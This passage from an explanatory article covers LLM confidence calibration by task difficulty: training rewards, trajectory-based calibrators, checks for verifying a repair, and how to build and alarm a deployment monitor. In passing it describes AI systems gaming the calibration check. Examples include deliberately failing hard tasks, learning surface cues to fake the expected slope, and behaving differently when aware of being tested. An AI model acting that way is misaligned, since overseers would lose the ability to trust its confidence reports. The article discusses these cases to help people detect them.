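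They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 questions, each with eight paragraphs of text. Each answer depended on two specific paragraphs, and the eight included both, one or neither of them, so the training data had a built-in scale of difficulty. The table compares the new reward with the ordinary one on new questions of the same kind and on six other datasets.

| Test | Reward | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
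|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind of question | Ordinary | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Same kind of question | With confidence penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Six other datasets | Ordinary | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Six other datasets | With confidence penalty | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The gain in AUROC matters most because it shows that the model did more than lower its confidence figures. That gain carried over almost fully to the other datasets, while the improvement in calibration carried over only partly. An ECE of 0.21 is much better than 0.46 but still poor.

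*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports similar transfer. A model trained only on mathematics became much better calibrated on obscure factual questions, although it could answer very few of them.

### Training agents on the outcome of the run

In October 2026, Hathidara extended this kind of reward to agents. At every step the agent states the chance that the whole run will succeed, and training scores that figure against the final outcome:

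reward for confidence = 1 − (c − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Training already runs each task several times, so collecting the outcomes requires no extra runs. Smaller terms in the reward keep the confidence figures in a readable format and discourage the agent from using only the ends of the scale.

In simulated household tasks, the untrained Qwen2.5-7B agent had the most extreme form of flat confidence. In one test with random sampling switched off, its stated confidence was 50% at the first step of all 64 tasks. Four versions of the training lowered expected calibration error (ECE) over all steps from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12 without reducing task success.

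Much of that drop came from learning how rarely the agent succeeds. About 20% of runs succeeded, but failed runs lasted longer, so only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful runs. Mean confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. Hathidara notes that an agent that always stated 5.7% would have an ECE near zero.

The evidence of better judgement is more modest. Over the first three steps, AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, compared with 0.71 for an agent rewarded only for the format. As described earlier, the agent had mainly learned to predict which tasks it would fail rather than which attempts would fail.

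Hathidara then repeated the training in a set of text adventure games. Over the first three steps, the agent did get better at telling successful from failing attempts at the same task (AUROC rose by 0.07), but the gain disappeared over the full run. Because this was a new round of training, it doesn't show that an agent trained on household tasks would have better confidence elsewhere.

### Estimating confidence from the agent's trajectory

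Another approach leaves the agent unchanged and estimates its chance of success from the record of the run. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) computed 48 features from the token probabilities of each run. The features describe how confidence changes between steps, how much it varies within a step, its level at the first and last steps, and the length of the run. The formula sigmoid(w · x + b) converts the features x into a probability of success. A version that dropped the less useful features generally did best.

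The table gives its results on three benchmarks: SimpleQA (factual questions), GPQA, and Humanity's Last Exam (a very hard expert test). The middle column uses the last step's token probabilities after temperature scaling.

| Benchmark | Measure | Stated confidence | Last step, rescaled | Trajectory features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | ECE | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| SimpleQA | AUROC | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
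| GPQA | ECE | 0.45 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| GPQA | AUROC | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | ECE | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.03 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | AUROC | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.64 |

The huge drop in ECE on Humanity's Last Exam is less impressive than it looks. Agents rarely succeed on that benchmark, and temperature scaling probably failed because it can't move confidence from above 50% to below it. The trajectory formula includes a shift b, so it can learn that success is rare and lower its estimates, but its AUROC was barely better. On the other two benchmarks, the features added information about which runs would succeed.

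Calibrators transferred better to tasks that resembled the ones they were trained on. A calibrator trained on SimpleQA had an ECE of 0.07 on HotpotQA, another set of factual questions, which was slightly lower than the ECE of a calibrator trained on HotpotQA itself. Its ECE on GPQA was 0.30.

The most relevant failure came when Zhang and colleagues trained a calibrator on MMLU-Pro and applied it to a harder exam, Humanity's Last Exam. It ranked the runs as well as a calibrator trained on the harder exam did (both had an AUROC of 0.645), but its probabilities were much less accurate, with an ECE of 0.50 instead of 0.03.

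Training on more varied tasks improved calibration. A calibrator trained on seven benchmarks and tested on an eighth, the assistant tasks in GAIA, had a lower ECE than one trained on GAIA (0.12 against 0.14), but it also had a lower AUROC (0.65 against 0.69).

### Verifying a repair

These results suggest four checks, all on tasks that played no part in the repair:

1. **Use new kinds of task.** Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, trained GPT-4.1-mini to state confidence based on how often its sampled answers agreed. On new questions of the kinds used in training, ECE fell by 0.57 on average. On three unfamiliar benchmarks it fell by only 0.03, and on one of them, about common misconceptions, it rose from 0.10 to 0.18.
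2. **Use a new difficulty scale.** A model trained on questions with missing paragraphs may have learned to notice missing paragraphs. The evaluator should repeat the slope procedure with difficulty that comes from something else, such as longer chains of reasoning. The margins in the LifeEval test of Michael and colleagues are another ready-made scale.
3. **Compute AUROC within each tier.** In the three-tier example, correction by tier raised overall AUROC, but within each tier it was still 0.50. The repair told users which tiers to distrust, but nothing about which answers.
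4. **Compare accuracy in each tier before and after.** A model that deliberately failed hard tasks and reported 0% on them would be perfectly calibrated there.

Another useful check is to ask for confidence in a different way. After training, the model tested by Steyvers and colleagues was better at rating its confidence in single answers, but no better at saying which of two questions it was more likely to get right. Training on both tasks improved both for GPT-4.1-mini, but Llama 3.1 70B did worse on comparisons than when it was trained on comparisons alone.

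These checks matter most when developers have trained on the slope. A good slope is normally evidence that a system has information about its chances of success, because confidence would otherwise rarely follow accuracy. But a system trained on the slope can instead learn to state lower confidence when a prompt is long or contains the word "olympiad", and its slope will look right on any test where those cues correlate with difficulty.

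Suppose 80% of systems with informative confidence pass the slope check, meaning their confidence falls as tasks get harder, and 20% of other systems also pass. Systems with informative confidence are then four times as likely to pass. If training on the slope raises those rates to 95% and 85%, they are only about 1.1 times as likely to pass, so passing is almost no evidence that a system's confidence is informative. Passing also does little to rule out deception, since a system trained to produce the expected slope would produce it whether or not it was honest.

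A reward for accurate confidence on each answer, like the one Damani and colleagues used, is a better target than the slope, because a model can't maximise it just by recognising the tier. But training on it also weakens the evidence from later tests that resemble the training. Fedorova and colleagues avoid this problem by never using their corrected scores to train the model, so training doesn't push it to change its reasoning to suit them. Developers who do train on confidence should keep at least one difficulty scale and one way of measuring confidence out of the training, and judge the repair by those.

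## Running the check as a monitor

Once a system is in service, the check becomes harder to run. Correct answers often arrive late or never, so the operator can't compute accuracy for most tasks. The operator also has to estimate each task's difficulty in advance, because a new request has no benchmark label. The mix of tasks also changes over time.

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026) reviews monitoring methods and finds that they rely heavily on indirect evidence, such as shifts in the input data or scores from a model acting as judge. It concludes that these methods are better at finding visible changes than at showing whether the changes do harm.

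Confidence is one of these indirect signs. If a system is calibrated, its mean confidence over a batch of tasks estimates its accuracy, so a drop can warn of errors before anyone marks an answer. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) points out that this warning fails when the right answers to familiar questions change, as in the date shifts described earlier, because confidence can stay high while accuracy falls. People therefore have to mark some answers.

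A change in the mix of tasks can also look like a change in the system. Suppose 5% of tasks are in the hardest tier, where mean confidence is 60%, and mean confidence on the rest is 90%. The overall mean is 88.5%. If the share of hardest tasks rises to 20%, the overall mean falls to 84%, although confidence within each tier has not changed. The monitor should therefore compare confidence tier by tier.

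### Building the monitor

A workable monitor compares live confidence with a reference measured before release and tracks accuracy by grading a small sample of answers. The reference consists of accuracy, mean confidence, and the slope of each across the difficulty tiers. The evaluator should measure it on tasks like those the system will receive, using the same prompt and the same method of estimating difficulty as in live use.

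Using the same difficulty estimate for the reference and the live data matters because a quick estimate will put some tasks in the wrong tier. Suppose accuracy is 90% on easy tasks and 50% on hard ones, with equal numbers of each, and the estimate misplaces a fifth of both. Accuracy in the estimated tiers is then 82% and 58%, a fall of 24 points instead of 40. The fall in confidence shrinks in the same proportion, as long as the sorting errors are unrelated to confidence. If the reference came from perfectly sorted tasks, the live slope would look too flat from the first day.

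The difficulty estimate must be available before the system answers and be independent of the confidence being monitored. It could use the topic, the number of documents involved, the success rate on similar past tasks, a rating from another model, or an out-of-distribution score. Zhang and colleagues use the number of steps an agent takes as a rough indicator of complexity, but it is unsuitable here because it is known only at the end of the run. Failing runs also tend to be longer, so the outcome would influence the difficulty tier.

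The operator should also keep a fixed set of marked tasks and rerun it whenever the model version or settings change. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends this for researchers who use language models to label data, and advises them to pause or roll back if reliability drops materially. Regular reruns also help, because a provider can replace a model without changing its public name. If results on the fixed set stay the same while the live slope changes, the live tasks have probably changed.

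### Tracking confidence and accuracy

If a service handles 10,000 tasks a day and 5% of them are in the hardest tier, that tier receives 3,500 tasks a week. With a standard deviation of 20 points in confidence, the weekly mean has a margin of error of about 0.7 points either way, so even a small change in confidence will show up quickly.

Accuracy takes longer to measure because people have to mark the answers. Suppose they mark 100 randomly chosen answers from each tier every week. If accuracy in the hardest tier is 40%, the margin of error for one week is about 10 points. Narrowing it to 5 points takes about 370 marked answers, or nearly four weeks.

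The hardest tier has only 5% of the tasks, so a random sample of 100 tasks would contain about five hard ones. It therefore makes sense to mark as many answers from that tier as from each of the others. But when the operator computes accuracy for the whole service, they should weight each tier's result by its share of the tasks.

Cacioli advises planning sample sizes around the expected number of errors, because the validity screen described earlier needs at least 35 errors to certify that a model is confident in nearly everything. At 40% accuracy, one week's sample from the hardest tier contains about 60 errors, but an easy tier with 95% accuracy would take about seven weeks to produce 35.

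*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that people keep reviewing a mixture of ordinary, flagged and borderline cases after release. If they review only flagged cases, they won't learn what the monitor misses. Flagged and borderline cases help reviewers find faults, but the accuracy estimate should come from a random sample alone, because flagged cases will usually contain more errors.

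### When to raise an alarm

A monitor that runs a statistical test every day at the usual 5% significance level will average about 18 false alarms a year even if nothing changes. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) proposes a calibration monitor that avoids this problem. Its operator chooses a limit, such as 5%, on the chance that a stable system will ever set off an alarm, however long the monitoring lasts.

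A cruder rule is to require significance at the 1% level in two successive weeks. If the weeks are independent, one such test has about a 0.5% chance of a false alarm in a year. The weekly batches must not overlap, and the calculation should include the uncertainty in the reference, because an error there would affect every week in the same way.

Statistical significance isn't enough when a tier has thousands of tasks, since a harmless change of one point can pass the test. The rule should also set a minimum size. For example, the operator could require a change of at least 5 points in either of these quantities:

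- **The fall in mean confidence from the easiest tier to the hardest.** This is available for every task. If it shrinks, the confidence slope has become flatter.
- **Overconfidence in each tier of the marked sample.** This can rise because confidence has gone up or because accuracy has gone down.

If an update makes the system better at hard tasks, its confidence on them should rise, so a flatter confidence slope is not necessarily a fault. An alarm based on confidence alone should therefore prompt reviewers to mark more answers from the hardest tier before anyone restricts the system.

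### What a monitor can do with one answer

The slope measures how average confidence changes between difficulty tiers, so calculating it requires a batch of answers. High confidence on a single hard task is not suspicious in itself. If a system gets 40% of the hardest tasks right, a good confidence signal should be high for those answers.

For a single answer, the monitor can look up how often past answers in the same difficulty tier, with the same stated confidence, were right. If a system states 95% confidence on a task in the hardest tier, but only 40% of such answers were marked right, 40% is the better estimate of the chance that the new answer is right, and the monitor can flag it for review. Until there are enough marked answers at each confidence level, the monitor can use the success rate of the whole tier.

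Different kinds of task may need different thresholds. *Beyond Confidence* found that models' self-assessments predicted success better on factual questions than on questions that needed a lot of reasoning. With a single threshold for both, the monitor would probably accept too many of the reasoning answers.

### The review load

Suppose the service gets 200 of its 500 hardest daily tasks right and 300 wrong, and states at least 90% confidence in 80% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones. A monitor that flags all of these high-confidence answers would flag 80% of the wrong answers (its hit rate) and 80% of the right ones (its false-alarm rate).

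Suppose a second check, such as another model reading the answer, flags 70% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones, regardless of the system's stated confidence. The table compares three ways to use these signals if each review takes ten minutes. In the last row, accuracy on the other 9,500 tasks is 95%.

| Answers flagged | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | Flags that are errors | Review hours a day |
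|---|---|---|---|---|
| All confident answers in the hardest tier | 240 of 300 | 160 of 200 | 60% | 67 |
| Only those that the second check doubts | 168 of 300 | 32 of 200 | 84% | 33 |
| Answers in all other tiers that the second check doubts | 333 of 475 | 1,805 of 9,025 | 16% | 356 |

The first rule flags right and wrong answers at the same rate, so flagging 400 hard tasks at random would work just as well. The rule is useful only because so many answers in the hard tier are wrong. The second check works equally well in every tier, but most of its flags in the easier tiers are false alarms because errors there are rare.

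Chow's rule for declining also applies to reviews. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a paper on content moderation, weighs similar costs when deciding which answers to send to a person. If a review costs $5, an undetected error costs $20 and the reviewer catches every error, review pays when more than 25% of the answers are wrong. At those costs, the flags in the easier tiers are not worth reviewing. But the 200 confident hard answers that the second check clears include 72 errors, or 36%, so reviewing those would pay too if enough reviewers were available.

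If confidence still separates right answers from wrong ones within the tier, reviewers should start with the least confident answers. *Proxy Confidence* (2026) estimated confidence in an agent's actions from a second model's token probabilities. In runs with inserted errors, where only one action per run could be checked, checking the least confident action repaired the error 92% of the time on one dataset and 65% on another, compared with 42% and 40% for checking a random action. The benefit was smaller for natural errors, where accepting only the most confident half of the actions or runs raised accuracy by 5 to 16 points on three datasets.

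### Matching the response to the evidence

A single doubtful answer and a fault in a whole tier call for different responses.

| Evidence | Response |
|---|---|
| High confidence in a tier where few such answers have been right | Send the answer to a person |
| Low confidence at the end of a run | Retry the task |
| Low accuracy in a tier, with no matching fall in confidence | Restrict the system to easier tiers |
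| A change in slope that no known change explains | Open an investigation |

The operator should not let the system decide when to involve a person. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) studied language models that could either act on their own decision or pass the decision to a human. The models were miscalibrated and inconsistent about when to pass decisions on, and their behaviour varied substantially between models.

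Retrying is useful when an agent finishes with low confidence, but confidence during the run gives only weak early warning. When Li and colleagues tested their research agents, flagging every run with confidence below 80% at the halfway point caught 62% of failures. Of the flagged runs, 68% went on to fail, which is hardly better than chance because 62% of all runs failed. At the end, flagging runs with confidence below 90% caught 76% of failures, and 88% of the flagged runs had failed.

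They then compared two ways of acting on low confidence. In one, the agent paused to reflect and change its plan whenever its confidence dropped below 80% during a run. In the other, it finished the run and started again if its final confidence was below 90%, knowing that its previous answer was probably wrong. For a similar number of steps, starting again gave higher accuracy with both models and on all three benchmarks. The methods differ in more than timing, so the result doesn't show that acting early is always worse. An agent that has changed files or sent messages may also be unable to start again from the same state.

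Retrying does nothing about failures that end with high confidence. Even with the 90% threshold, about a quarter of the failed runs would not have triggered a retry. If one tier has many such failures, the operator should send all its tasks to people or stop accepting them until a repair has passed the checks described earlier. This depends on the difficulty estimate, so a hard task that looks easy will still get through.

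An investigation should begin with ordinary causes. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes an annotation tool that assigned a confidence of 1.0 to every label it read from older files. A similar bug in a monitor would produce flat confidence without any change in the model. If the software works correctly and the fixed test set shows that the model has changed, the investigator can compare the model's internal confidence with its stated confidence and test whether the stated confidence changes with incentives. Flat confidence alone is weak evidence of deception and does not justify treating the system as deceptive.

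### Current practice

No one appears to have published a description of a deployed monitor that compares confidence across difficulty tiers, though companies may run such monitors privately. Published designs include parts of this check. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a review, lists confidence scores among the measures people track when they have no correct answers to compare against. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) compares average uncertainty in recent inputs with a reference, then computes expected calibration error (ECE) once the correct answers arrive. Doing both separately for each difficulty tier would make it a version of this check.

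*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) proposes that agents keep a running estimate of their confidence. The estimate should drop if a separate checker's scores decline, if results contradict the agent's early assumptions, or if the agent has used 80% of its budget to complete 30% of the task. The agent should also trust its outputs less in situations unlike those it has seen before. The method adjusts confidence for difficulty but does not test whether the adjustment is large enough.

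It is unclear whether leading developers measure calibration by task difficulty before release. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews Anthropic's November 2026 system card, a report on the abilities and safety tests of its latest models. None of the review's headings mentions calibration by difficulty, though the card's honesty tests could include it. The review quotes a finding from a biology exercise that Claude Mythos 5.2 is "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty", meaning it overrated how original its ideas were. The quoted passage gives no confidence figures.

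Tests before release also have a more general weakness, since a system aware of the check could produce the expected slope. Recent models often suspect that they are being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2, in which a judge scored readings of the model's internal activity. In 43% of the transcripts, the readings linked awareness of a test to a choice the model made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The audits did not concern confidence figures, and cheema complains that Anthropic gives little indication of how far this awareness changes the model's behaviour. OpenAI likewise warns in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that finding no failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability in other settings. Operators should therefore mark answers from real use even when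 the slope was good before release.
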